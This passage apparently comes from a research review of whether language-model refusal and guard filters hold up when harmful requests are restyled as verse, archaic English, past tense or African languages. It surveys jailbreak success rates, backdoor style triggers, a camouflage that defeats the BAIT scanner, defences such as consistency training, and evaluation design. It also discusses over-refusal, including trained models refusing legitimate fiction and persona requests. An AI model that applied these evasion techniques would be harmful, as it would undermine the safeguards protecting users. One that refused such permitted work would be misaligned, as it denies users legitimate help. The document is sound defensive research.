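| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 94.2 | 80.3 | 64.6 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

NeMoGuard was already a poor fit for this test in English. If all its flags were correct, its scores imply that it caught about 23% of the violations in English and 0.7% in the African languages. This fall is real but not typical. PolyGuard's steady scores in the middle of the table don't show that it copes well with African languages, because about half the conversations break their policy and a guard that flagged every conversation would score about 67.

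Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AfriGuard*, found much the same with separate prompts in ten African languages, half of them safe and half unsafe. Nearly half of the guards had an F1 score, averaged over both classes, of 53.1 or lower, and random guessing would score about 50. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harm, while the other guards mostly flagged harmless prompts. General-purpose models usually did better. The best open one, with 9 billion parameters and extra training on African languages, scored 90.6.

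Azime and colleagues also trained a guard with only 270 million parameters on their own data, and describe it as competitive with models up to 30 times larger. That is a low standard, because ShieldGemma 9B, the guard in their direct comparison, averaged only 53.1 in the African languages. The training and test prompts also came from the same language model, so the small guard may have learned patterns specific to that model's writing.

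Listing a language as supported doesn't guarantee that a guard works well in it, either. The table below shows how three multilingual guards did on the sentences that Sabadin and colleagues used. Each cell gives results for English, Arabic and romanized Hindi.

| Guard | Hateful sentences missed, % | Harmless sentences flagged, % |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 15, 50, 72 | 41, 43, 23 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 9, 63, 77 | 26, 29, 20 |
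| PolyGuard 7B | 1, 16, 40 | 61, 69, 57 |

PolyGuard missed the least hate, but it flagged more than half of the harmless sentences. Its training covered both Arabic and Hindi, yet it ranked a hateful sentence above a harmless one only 59% of the time in Arabic and 54% in Hindi, barely better than chance. The Hindi result may be due to the script as much as the language. These guards are designed to judge requests to a chatbot, not hate speech, but that can't explain why the same guard does so much better in English. Sabadin and colleagues also have ties to a company that builds moderation systems.

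Larger guards do better, but only on text that a model already handles fairly well. In the other nine languages, the larger Qwen3Guard ranked the sentences correctly 81% of the time on average, compared with 65% for the small one. In Arabic and romanized Hindi, it gained at most four points. Results for classical Chinese also suggest that a small guard can work well if it is trained on the right text. Ming and colleagues describe a 1.7-billion-parameter guard whose F1 on classical Chinese prompts from real traffic rose from 72.7 to 96.7 after training on new harmful and harmless examples. Its score on a published attack that the new examples didn't include rose from 74.8 to 94.0. Qwen3Guard 8B, which had no such training, scored 93.4 on the real traffic but only 61.1 on the published attack.

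A lack of relevant training therefore best explains why guards fail on unfamiliar languages and registers, while vocabulary probably matters more for indirect requests in English. The guards' limited understanding also contributes, but a guard much smaller than the model it protects can still do well. Apart from Sangfor's, the guards in these tests are models anyone can download, so the filters that large AI companies run on their own products may perform quite differently.

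### Guard models that check answers

An answer that gives practical help usually has to be clear, even when metaphor obscures the purpose of the prompt. For example, if someone asks in verse how to bake without yeast, a useful answer still has to name baking soda. Checking answers should therefore work well when only the prompt is in an unusual form.

The verse study by Bisconti and colleagues gives some indirect support for this. The study used a majority vote of three judge models to label answers as unsafe, so an answer filter using the same vote would have blocked every answer the study counted as unsafe. This doesn't show how many unsafe answers the judges missed, and running three large models on every answer would be expensive. But all three judges were also among the models that answered the poems, so at least some models can recognize harm in an answer after failing to refuse the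 request.

The advantage shrinks when the answer is also in an unusual form. The conversations in UbuntuGuard include the chatbot's replies, and the guards still did much worse in African languages. If a prompt asks for an answer in verse or in code, the filter again has to classify restyled text. An answer filter that looks for harmful content also won't stop a planted trigger whose output is harmless in itself, such as an instruction to visit a website.

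A filter that waits for the whole answer delays it, and one that checks the answer as it appears may let the first part through. General-purpose models can also refuse to act as filters. When Azime and colleagues tested judge models, some blocked the unsafe material they were supposed to assess.

### Scanners that search a model for planted triggers

A scanner examines the model itself, before anyone uses it. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built one, *Patronus*, for backdoors that survive further training. The attacks they studied make a model represent all texts containing the trigger almost identically. In a poisoned version of BERT, the representations of texts with a trigger had an average similarity of 0.99 (the maximum is 1), compared with 0.69 for ordinary texts. To find the trigger, Patronus inserts candidate words into ordinary texts and keeps replacing them with words that make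 the altered texts' representations more similar to one another and less similar to those of the originals.

Patronus found at least one trigger in 435 of 436 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 15 clean ones. But it can only find triggers in the vocabulary it searches. It can test "cf" or "heterogenous" but not a sentence structure or biblical English, although it might find a telltale word such as "behold".

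BAIT, another scanner, avoids this limit by searching for the planted output instead of the trigger. It looks for a sequence of words that the model produces with unusual consistency across ordinary inputs. Jiali Wei and colleagues ran it on 240 models with style triggers, and it found the planted sentence in 220 of them (92%), compared with 80% of models with an inserted-word trigger. So backdoors with style triggers aren't inherently harder to find this way. But after the researchers added a simple camouflage during fine-tuning, BAIT's success rate fell to 27% for style triggers and 35% for inserted words, while the backdoors remained about as effective. BAIT can also mistake memorized text for a planted output, as it did when it reported a standard line of web-page code in a clean Llama 3.1.

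This approach depends on the trigger always producing the same output. If a trigger made the model answer harmful requests of every kind, there would be no single sentence to search for.

### Recognizing the form itself

Restyled text that gets past these filters can still be easy to detect by its style. Classifiers can learn to recognize biblical style, and one trained by Sorokoletova and colleagues told verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that style triggers are not stealthy and that defenders could easily catch them by monitoring inputs. After style transfer, the average similarity between texts was 0.99, compared with 0.88 for clean texts and 0.89 for texts with an inserted trigger word. The restyled texts also shared almost no words with their originals.

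This is compatible with ONION's failure, because a text can be obviously biblical without containing an improbable word. But Zhao and colleagues base their argument on measured similarities, not on a working filter with a known false-alarm rate. A tight cluster is visible only to someone who has many of the texts, and the attacker in the support-ticket scenario might send just one. A defender also can't check how far a text has moved from its original, because they never see the original. A defender who already suspects a particular style could train a classifier to recognize it, but otherwise they would have to guess which of many possible styles matters.

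A filter that detects only form, even perfectly, flags harmful and harmless poems equally often. If one poem in a thousand is harmful, so is one flagged poem in a thousand, and the flag adds no information about whether a poem is harmful. The share of a filter's flags that are correct follows the same formula as the share of a backdoor's activations that the attacker caused, with harmful prompts in place of triggered ones.

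An imperfect detector would block even more harmless prompts. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a chatbot receives a million prompts a day, of which 10,000 are in verse and 10 of those are harmful. A detector that is right 98.5% of the time for both verse and prose would flag 9,850 poems and 14,850 pieces of prose. The company would block nearly 25,000 prompts to stop about 10 harmful poems.

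Sangfor's guard had this problem with role-play. Before retraining, it flagged 97% of harmful role-play prompts but also 67% of harmless ones, so it had learned to treat role-play as a sign of harm. If 1% of role-play prompts are harmful, only 1.4% of its flags would be correct. After training on both harmful and harmless role-play, it still caught 98% of the harmful prompts but flagged only 1.7% of the harmless ones. At the same base rate, 37% of its flags would be correct, so most would still be wrong.

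Detecting form is more useful when the form is very rare. A company could hold back the occasional support ticket in biblical English with little disruption. It could also use the detector to decide which prompts need a slower, more careful check. But if the form is a language or a dialect, flagging it means treating its speakers as suspicious.

### Rewriting text before checking it

A company can try to defend against restyled text by rewriting every prompt in plain prose or translating it into English. It can run its filter on the rewritten prompt and still give the model the original, so a user who wants comments on a sonnet can still get them. This could help against jailbreaks, but it doesn't disable a backdoor, because the model still receives the trigger. To disable the backdoor, the company has to give the model the rewritten text, and then any errors in the rewriting affect ordinary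 users.

Qi and colleagues tested the second version on film reviews. Translating each review into Chinese and back reduced the success of the sentence-structure trigger only slightly, to between 84% and 92%. Back-translation apparently leaves much of the sentence structure in place. Rewriting every review with a common sentence structure worked better, reducing success to between 57% and 69%. Both methods also made an unpoisoned BERT less accurate on ordinary reviews, by 7 points with back-translation and 10 with the common structure. The researchers consider neither method practical.

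The remaining success rates probably overstate how much of the backdoor survived. Inserted-word triggers, which don't depend on sentence structure, still succeeded about 57% to 61% of the time after the second method. Either the software copied the trigger words into its rewrites, or it changed the meaning of many reviews and so caused new errors. The paraphrasing software dates from 2018, and a current language model would make far fewer mistakes.

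For jailbreaks, rewriting the poem helps a guard that relies on explicit words only if the rewrite states the request plainly. If the rewriting model removes the rhyme and line breaks but keeps the metaphors, the guard will still miss the request. A plain rewrite requires the model to work out the request's purpose, which is the difficult part, so the model may as well judge the request too. It could also read a harmful purpose into an innocent poem. The main studies of verse don't appear to have tested this defense.

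Translation could help more with low-resource languages, where requests are often already explicit. On UbuntuGuard, gpt-oss-safeguard 20B scored 78.3 when everything was in an African language and 97.3 on the English originals, so perfect translation could raise its score by at most about 19 points. Real translation would help less, especially for the languages that need it most. Abdullahi and colleagues kept only pairs whose policy and conversation both scored above 70% for translation quality, which left 98 of 388 test pairs in Igbo. They dropped Tumbuka, a language of Malawi and its neighbors, because its translations scored close to zero.

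## Whether training can make refusal independent of form

Filters leave the model unchanged, but developers can also train it so that its decision to refuse depends less on the form of a request. They can add refusals of requests written in more forms to the training data, or use consistency training, which teaches the model to respond to a restyled prompt as it already responds to the plain one. Either way, developers have to choose some forms to train on, and attackers can use others.

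### Adding refusals in more forms

Grammatical tense was an early test case. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) rephrased harmful requests that models refused as questions about the past, much like changing "How do people bake bread without yeast?" to "How did people bake bread without yeast?" The attack success rate on GPT-4o rose from 1% to 57% with one rewrite per request, and to 88% with up to 20. Future-tense rewrites also worked, but less often (61% with up to 20).

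The researchers then tried to close the gap in GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each followed by the same one-sentence refusal. They mixed in ordinary conversations so that it wouldn't refuse everything. They tested it on 50 other harmful requests and on 100 harmless ones about similar topics.

| Share of refusals in the fine-tuning data | Past-tense attack success, % | Harmless requests refused, % |
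|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74 | 3 |
| 2% | 24 | 6 |
| 5% | 0 | 22 |
| 10% | 2 | 32 |
| 30% | 0 | 61 |

Fewer than 400 examples were enough to fix the problem, but fixing it completely made the model refuse at least a fifth of the harmless requests. The 2% mixture looks like a better tradeoff. Llama 3 8B, which had no such training, had a higher attack success rate (27%) and more over-refusal (19%) than the model trained on that mixture. More varied refusals might also have caused less over-refusal, since *Refuse without Refusal* found that stock refusal statements contribute to it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion don't report how often the fine-tuned models refused innocent questions about history, where over-refusal would be most likely.

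The test requests were new, but they were in the past tense, like those in the training data. The experiment therefore shows that refusal can generalize to new content in the same form, but not that learning to refuse past-tense requests helps with any other form.

Xiao and colleagues propose SafeStyle, a defense for developers who fine-tune a model that is already fairly safe. Fine-tuning on harmless requests in one style weakens refusal in that style, so SafeStyle adds 50 harmful requests in the same style, each paired with a refusal, to the fine-tuning data. For example, a developer with 10,000 harmless requests for poems would add 50 harmful requests for poems. The table shows the change in attack success in the matching style, in percentage points. Each figure is an average over three models with 3, 8 and 12 billion parameters, calculated from the published results.

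| Requested style | No safety examples | Safety examples in mixed styles | SafeStyle |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +20.8 | 0.0 | −2.7 |
| Poem | +32.2 | +14.7 | −2.4 |
| News story | +25.2 | +6.8 | −9.4 |
| Legal document | +57.0 | +20.0 | −6.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +7.7 | −3.1 | −31.7 |
| Code | +16.8 | +1.0 | −4.1 |

With SafeStyle, attack success ended below its starting level in all 18 combinations of model and style, and the models adapted to the new style about as well as with other defenses. The two smaller models often gave harmful answers in the Shakespearean style before any fine-tuning, so for that style the 50 examples corrected an existing weakness as well as preventing a new one.

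Mixed-style examples were almost as good for lists and code but clearly worse for poems and legal documents. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on requests for poems and varied the style of the added refusals. Only refusals of requests for poems fully preserved its safety. Matching helped less on two general-purpose datasets, where SafeStyle beat mixed-style examples by 0.6 to 5.8 points.

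Xiao and colleagues also conclude that SafeStyle protects against styles absent from the fine-tuning data, but the evidence is weak. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on either news stories or legal documents and averaged attack success over all six styles, including the one they had trained on. Fine-tuning on news stories does little general damage, so there was little to prevent. Fine-tuning on legal documents does much more, and SafeStyle prevented all of it, leaving attack success 1.5 points below its starting level. Mixed-style examples did nearly as well, at 0.9 points below. A few refusals of either kind can apparently preserve a model's existing tendency to refuse, but this test doesn't show whether they can teach it to refuse in a style where it never did.

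The prompts also only requested these styles, and none was itself a poem.

### Training on pairs of prompts

Consistency training starts from a pair of prompts: a plain request x, which the model handles correctly, and a version x′ with something added or changed that shouldn't affect the response. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two ways of using such pairs. One, which they took from earlier work, trains the model's outputs. The original model, with parameters θ₀, answers the plain prompt, and its answer y becomes the target for the changed prompt:

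$$L_{\text{output}}=-\sum_t \ln p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\,x'),\qquad y\sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)$$

If the model refuses the plain request, it learns to give the same refusal to the changed one. Nobody has to write the refusals, and the targets can't be out of date, as they could be if they came from an older model or policy.

The other method trains the model's internal state. It penalizes the squared distance between the state h that the changed prompt produces and the state that the plain prompt produced in the original model, averaged over layers ℓ and tokens t:

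$$L_{\text{activation}}=\operatorname{mean}_{t,\ell}\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,\ell}(x')-h_{\theta_0,t,\ell}(x)\big\rVert^2$$

This requires matching tokens in the two prompts. Training went wrong when the researchers applied the penalty at every position, so they restricted the penalty to the identical text at the end. That works when a jailbreak only adds text before an unchanged request. But a poem and its prose original may share nothing except the marker that closes the user's turn, which leaves the method almost nothing to compare. Training on outputs is the more natural choice for verse, register or script.

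Irpan and colleagues tested four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two methods worked equally well against sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, but output training worked better against jailbreaks. Neither method teaches the model good behavior it didn't already have, so if a model answers a harmful request in plain prose, output training will teach it to answer the same request written as a poem.

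A weakness of output training is that the targets stay fixed while the model changes. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that models then memorize the surface forms in the training data. In their version, the model being trained writes its own answer y to the changed prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request, scores that answer token by token, and training reduces

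$$\sum_t\Big[\ln p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\,x')-\ln p_{\theta_0}(y_t\mid y_{<t},\,x)\Big],\qquad y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x')$$

If the model starts to comply with a jailbreak, the frozen copy assigns those words a very low probability, because it would have refused. The sum is then large, and training pushes the model away from that answer. Training therefore corrects the mistakes the model currently makes, instead of having it imitate a fixed list of answers.

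Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful requests paired with jailbreaks that used devices such as role-play, then tested them on 100 other requests. They also trained a separate attacking model against each defended one, which is a harder test than a fixed set of prompts. The defended models resisted about 99% of the time. It is unclear how much this improves on ordinary output training, which resisted 87% of the time according to the abstract but was broken on 87% of requests according to the introduction. The new method also largely preserved general ability, whereas ordinary output training caused losses that included a 28-point drop on a set of math problems.

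*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results. Five open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters were trained on jailbreaks and tested on three sets of harmful requests. Output training barely changed the average attack success rate. On the ClearHarm set, for example, the rate was 36% with output training and 35% without it. Training the models to keep the same attention weights lowered the ClearHarm average to 27%, but raised Qwen3-4B's rate from 6% to 27%. The paper doesn't make clear whether the test requests contained jailbreak text. If they were plain, output training had nothing to correct, since it only teaches a model to treat a changed request like the plain one.

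An appendix to the same paper reports a much more impressive result, in which output training raised Gemma 3 27B's refusals on ClearHarm from 49% to 87%. The training data contained no jailbreaks and was meant to keep the model calm when a user repeatedly rejected its answers. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, without a consistency objective, raised refusals to 65%, so about 40% of the gain had nothing to do with consistency. The main text, however, reports 49% and 87% as attack success rates and concludes that the training made the model *less* safe. The untrained model's rate is close to half on either reading, so it doesn't help show which is correct. Until someone resolves this contradiction, the result isn't evidence for or against consistency training.

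None of these three papers appears to have tested verse, an archaic register or an unusual script. The changes they studied were mostly added text, such as a user's opinion, a role to play or a list of facts. Output training could, without modification, use pairs of prose and verse, such as the prose benchmark and verse conversions that Bisconti and colleagues used. No one seems to have published this experiment.

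### Removing planted triggers

A planted trigger is harder to train away, because the defender usually doesn't know what it is. The simplest approach is to keep training on clean data and hope the backdoor fades. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2025) tested this on BERT film-review classifiers, with either the *Hidden Killer* sentence structure or a textual style as the planted trigger. After clean fine-tuning, the classifiers still labeled 42% of unfavorable reviews as favorable when the reviews had the trigger structure, and 35% when they had the trigger style. Removing the attention heads that seemed least useful for clean reviews reduced these rates to 32% and 28% at best. Fine-tuning with a higher learning rate did almost as well, at 33% and 28%, so removing heads added little. Some of the remaining errors are probably ordinary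 mistakes on badly paraphrased reviews.

A defender who can guess the trigger can use a form of consistency training. In *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026) look for suspicious clusters in the training data, estimate the trigger from them and add it to clean texts. They then train the classifier to give the same prediction and have a similar internal state with and without the trigger. An older method, which trains the classifier away from the attacker's label, can leave it dependent on the trigger, so a news story containing the trigger that it used to label as sports may now be labeled as business.

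They tested inserted words, a fixed phrase and the *Hidden Killer* sentence structure as triggers, but no style triggers. They also trained a fresh model on clean data for comparison, as Shen and colleagues recommend. In one case, this comparison showed that the repaired BERT had almost no backdoor effect left. Its accuracy on texts with the sentence-structure trigger was 74.7%, and the clean model's was 74.8%, although the repaired model still assigned the attacker's label to 48% of the texts that should have had another label. With this trigger, the repaired model's accuracy was within about 5 points of the clean model's in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and task. The exception was Mistral 7B on news topics, at 47% compared with 79% for the clean model.

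*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* removes backdoors from models that write text, without estimating the trigger. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, here the word "BadMagic", and then trains the model to refuse harmful requests that contain it. The defender hopes this will also remove the unknown backdoor. This is plausible because, in the models' later layers, different kinds of trigger shifted the internal state in similar directions. The table shows the results for a Llama 3.1 8B that was poisoned to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present.

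| Unknown trigger | No defense, trigger success % | More refusals without a trigger, % | Dummy backdoor, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8 | 57.6 | 1.0 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9 | 87.9 | 7.1 |
| Question starting with a word such as "how" | 77.8 | 24.2 | 2.0 |

Training on plain refusals hardly affected the Shakespearean trigger, but training on a single nonsense word cut its success rate from 93% to 7%, even though the defender's data contained nothing in Shakespearean style. The test used only 99 requests and counted any response without a typical refusal phrase as a success, but these limitations can't easily explain such a large drop.

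But the defender has to know what the attacker wanted the model to do. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult users didn't reliably remove one that made it answer harmful requests. The researchers also didn't test attackers who knew about the defense and designed their triggers to work differently inside the model.

Consistency training can work similarly when the defender knows the trigger. Gautam and colleagues used models that had learned to misbehave after a particular system prompt. Training on fewer than 200 pairs per model reduced misbehavior after that prompt from 29–40% to nearly zero, and most paraphrases of the prompt also stopped triggering it. The prompt was an instruction describing the bad behavior, so paraphrases kept its meaning, whereas a register or a sentence structure has no comparable meaning to paraphrase.

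### Will invariance spread to new forms?

Researchers optimistic about these methods expect a model trained on a limited number of forms to learn a general rule, such as "respond to the request and ignore its form". Skeptics expect it to learn only the forms it was trained on, so that each new form needs its own examples.

Several results support the view that training against one form can carry over to others. Han and colleagues' models held up against an attacker that could change its approach, and the dummy backdoor removed triggers of other kinds. Gautam and colleagues also tested prompts that list biographical facts about a person, which can lead a model to answer as that person. After they trained a model to ignore such facts about Hitler, it also stopped adopting any of 43 other personas. If a model already recognizes harm in a restyled request, it may need to learn only once that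 it should refuse when it recognizes harm.

Skeptics can reply that ordinary refusal training was already an attempt to teach something general, and it failed to generalize from the present tense to the past. In the experiment by Klerings and colleagues, refusals of commands barely carried over to conditionals, and SafeStyle fully protected against requests for poems only when it included refusals of such requests. The persona result is also limited, since none of Gautam and colleagues' methods solved the problem when the same facts came after the question instead of before it.

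So far, researchers have mostly shown that training generalizes to similar cases: new requests in a familiar form, other people's biographies, and paraphrases of a known trigger. The dummy backdoor is the main exception, but it may be a special case. The planted triggers all activated the same behavior, which training had installed in similar ways, so removing one could disable the others. The natural gaps for verse, Yoruba and romanized Bangla may not share a mechanism. On present evidence, there is no good reason to assume that a model trained to refuse harmful requests in verse will also refuse them in archaic prose.

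If the skeptics are right, closing each gap may still take only 50 to 400 examples, but forms can be combined. Ten registers, ten scripts and ten sentence structures make 1,000 combinations. Training on 50 examples of each would require 50,000 refusals, and that many could make the model over-refuse.

Neither side's theory solves a further problem with low-resource languages. Consistency training assumes that the model can understand the changed prompt, but some models understand very little Yoruba. Such a model could learn to match its English refusals only by memorizing the training examples or by refusing much of what people write in Yoruba.

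### Where the answer should depend on form

Complete invariance would be a mistake even if training could achieve it. Someone who asks for bread advice in couplets may want couplets back, but output training with prose targets teaches the model to reply in prose. Matching internal states goes further, and could make the model worse at noticing that it is reading a poem at all. A narrower goal is to keep only the decision constant:

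$$P(\text{refuse}\mid x')=P(\text{refuse}\mid x)\quad\text{whenever } x' \text{ and } x \text{ have the same intent}$$

The condition about intent is hard to meet, because rewriting often changes a request slightly. If the rewrite has become harmless, training the model to refuse it teaches it to over-refuse.

Sometimes the form of a request shows the user's intent. A user who asks for a translation of an insulting letter is quoting the insults, and a model that ignored this might refuse to help the person who received them. A question in the past tense may be a jailbreak, but it may also come from a historian. If a novelist asks for a character who is vile to his customers, a model can write that character without being rude to the novelist.

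Fiction is the hardest case, because attackers use it as a disguise. Han and colleagues show a prompt that asks for a film scene in which a swindler deceives a victim. Their trained model refuses, as it would refuse to write a real fraudulent message, and they present this as a success. But films about swindlers are common, and a screenwriter could reasonably consider the refusal excessive. The model that learned to ignore facts about Hitler also stopped speaking as Marie Curie or Shakespeare. Gautam and colleagues count this as robustness, but a history teacher might want the model to play those roles again.

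A better rule would depend on the kind of harm. Working instructions for causing harm are as usable in a story or a sonnet as in a manual, so a model that withholds them in one form should withhold them in every form. Whether an insult, threat or lie does harm depends on who is speaking to whom, and fiction or quotation can change that.

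## How to test whether refusal is independent of form

Suppose a developer trains a model on refusals in many forms and claims that it now refuses harmful requests however people write them. A few poems with no unsafe answers would be weak evidence for this claim, because a useful test has to be one that the model could fail. Researchers have tried many parts of such a test, mostly in separate studies, but no one seems to have combined them, and some parts are still only proposals.

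### Stating the claim so that it can fail

The claim that "refusal is independent of form" is untestable as stated, because there are endless forms and some differences will always turn up. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone comparing attack success rates first define what counts as a successful attack, which harmful requests the comparison covers, and what the attacker may do.

A claim that refusal is independent of form also needs a list of the forms it covers and a margin, which is the largest rise in unsafe answers that the developer would still call independence. Both requirements are proposals rather than established practice. A testable claim might be that, with one attempt per prompt, verse, legal English, Yoruba and Cyrillic spelling each raise the rate of unsafe answers by at most 3 percentage points.

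The test then estimates the rise for each form, with a 95% confidence interval. The claim is false for a form if the whole interval is above 3 points, and passes if the whole interval is below 3 points. If the interval includes 3 points, the test was too small to decide. Medical researchers use the same logic to show that a cheaper drug is no worse than the standard one. This rule prevents a developer from treating "we found no significant difference" as proof that there is none.

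Refusal is independent of form in a model that answers every harmful request, and also in one that refuses everything. So the developer also has to show that the model rarely gives unsafe answers to plainly worded requests and rarely refuses harmless ones.

### The measures

Take n harmful requests, each written in a standard wording (form 0) and in several other forms. Let u be 1 if request i gets an unsafe answer in form f, and 0 if it doesn't. The rate in each form is

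$$r_f=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_{i,f}$$

In this notation, the union of forms, with the standard one included, is

$$U=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{f}\,u_{i,f}$$

The newly unsafe share covers requests that are safe in the standard wording but unsafe in some other form:

$$N=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-u_{i,0})\,\max_{f\neq 0}\,u_{i,f}$$

Every request in the union was either unsafe from the start or newly unsafe, so U = r₀ + N.

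Over-refusal needs a harmless twin for each harmful request, on the same subject, with similar words and in the same forms. Let v be 1 if the model refuses the twin of request i in form f. Then

$$o_f=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_{i,f}$$

Zhou and colleagues used all of these measures except the matched twins, which they recommend for future work. Twins would also help check whether a model understands a form at all.

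Their results for Gemini 2.5 Pro show how much the choice of measure matters. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Form | Unsafe answers out of 370 |
|---|---|
| Standard wording | 55 |
| Paraphrase | 53 |
| Chinese translation | 29 |
| English with some Chinese phrases | 24 |
| Indirect question | 27 |
| At least one of the five | 103 |

The standard rate is 55/370 (14.9%), and the union is 103/370 (27.8%). The newly unsafe share is the difference, 48/370 (13.0%), with a 95% interval of 9.9% to 16.8%. Those 48 requests are 15.2% of the 315 that were safe in the standard wording, so a study has to state which total it uses.

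The average over all five forms is 10.2%, lower than the standard rate. A developer who reported the average would conclude that rewording makes Gemini safer, although nearly twice as many requests got an unsafe answer in at least one form as in the standard form alone. The average is relevant to users who each write in one of these forms at random, but the share of requests with an unsafe answer in at least one form is closer to what matters with an attacker who keeps rewording a request until something works.

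Zhou and colleagues adapted this approach from tests of general ability. They cite two 2024 papers, one in which Sclar and colleagues found that performance varies widely across equivalent prompt formats, and one in which Mizrahi and colleagues called for testing with many prompts instead of one. Averaging results over wordings is a reasonable way to summarize ability, but in safety tests it can hide the failures that matter most.

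The researchers also counted how often a model refused a request in some forms but not in others, whether or not the other responses were harmful. This happened with 38.6% of requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15% to 18% for the two GPT models. Unlike the union, this measure counts a change from a refusal to a vague but harmless reply, which could be an early sign that refusal depends on wording.

### What a clean score on 20 poems can show

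GPT-5 nano gave no unsafe answers to the 20 handwritten poems that Bisconti and colleagues tested. If its true rate on such poems is p, the chance of a clean score is (1 − p)²⁰. A standard 95% interval leaves out values of p that would make so low a score less than 2.5% likely, so its upper limit is the solution of

$$(1-p)^{20}=0.025\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.025^{1/20}\approx 0.168$$

A model that gives no unsafe answers to 20 poems could still have a true unsafe-answer rate of up to about 17%, or about one in six. Adding more poems lowers this limit slowly.

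| Prompts tested, none unsafe | Highest compatible rate, % |
|---|---|
| 20 | 16.8 |
| 50 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 3.6 |
| 370 | 1.0 |
| 1,200 | 0.3 |

A model with a real weakness can easily get a clean score on 20 poems, as the larger part of the same study shows. GPT-5 nano gave unsafe answers to 1.47% of the prompts in the benchmark converted to verse. At that rate, a set of 20 would produce no unsafe answers about 74% of the time.

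These limits apply to a single form, so a developer who wants to rule out rates above 1% in ten forms needs about 370 requests in each. The limits hold only if the prompts are a fair sample of the ones the claim covers, and 20 poems by the same few writers probably aren't.

### Controls

The first control is to check that each rewrite kept the intent of the request. Zhou and colleagues used a judge model for this, but it would be better for people who read the form fluently to compare each rewrite with its original before anyone collects answers.

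Even an accurate translation can turn a harmful request into a harmless one. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes a joint test in ten languages by government AI institutes. The Canadian team judged answers in Cantonese from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had expired in 2016. As a result, a prompt meant to test for copyright violations no longer did so.

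The original requests need checking too. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a published test. They judged that answering would clearly violate the relevant company policy for one prompt, be borderline for seven, and be clearly acceptable for two. If a model answers more prompts like these when their form changes, it may not have become any less safe.

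Length is a simpler problem. The poems that Sorokoletova and colleagues studied were much longer than the prose, and a long prompt might weaken refusal whether or not it rhymes. Researchers could match the lengths by writing shorter poems or adding neutral sentences to the prose, but the main verse studies did neither.

Every model should receive the same prompts, written in advance. If each model rewrites its own prompts, a model that writes bad poems will look safe. If one safety-trained model writes the prompts for the others, it may refuse to convert the worst requests, leaving only mild ones in the test. Zhou and colleagues mostly avoided such refusals by using machine translation, which doesn't refuse but can't write verse. If a model converts the requests into poems, people would have to check that it neither dropped nor softened anything.

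Tests with fixed prompts measure the effect of form fairly, but their results understate what a determined attacker can do. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) cites Nasr and colleagues, who got past twelve recent defenses in 2025 by adapting their attacks to each one. A model that passes a test with fixed prompts may still fail against someone who revises a poem after every refusal.

Repeated runs are necessary because models don't always give the same answer to the same prompt. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) scored ten answers to each of its prompts. Most prompts got the same score every time, but for nearly one in five the scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest.

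This matters most for the union. If form has no effect and a request has a 5% chance of an unsafe answer on each attempt, trying it in five forms gives a 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, chance of at least one unsafe answer. Researchers should compare the union over five forms with the union over five answers to the standard wording, and count only the excess as an effect of form. Zhou and colleagues made a similar check at the lowest randomness setting, but many products use higher settings, where repetition alone would probably produce unsafe answers to some requests that were answered safely at first.

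### Checking the judges in every form

Judge models need a separate check in each language and style. Raw agreement with people can be misleading when most answers are safe, so studies often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_{\text{observed}}-p_{\text{chance}}}{1-p_{\text{chance}}}$$

Zhou and colleagues had two judge models label the same 250 responses. The judges agreed on 95.2% of them, but each labeled about 92% safe, so they would have agreed on about 85% by chance, and kappa was only 0.67. The main judge agreed more closely with a human annotator, at 0.92 for English, 0.82 for Chinese and 0.81 for mixed text, although this check relied on one person and 185 responses.

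A judge that agrees with human annotators in one language may not agree with them in another. In the test by Vij and colleagues, the judge disagreed with annotators on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, but on 5% or less in four of the ten languages. Japanese has plenty of training text, so developers can't assume that a judge is reliable in every well-resourced language. The most common disagreements were over answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, which the judge often accepted.

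*IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, used 18 bilingual annotators to check 3,000 responses. It reports an average kappa of 0.63 across languages, but an average can hide a language where the judge is nearly useless. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a checklist that covers whether researchers had people evaluate at least some answers in every language and documented the annotators' language skills.

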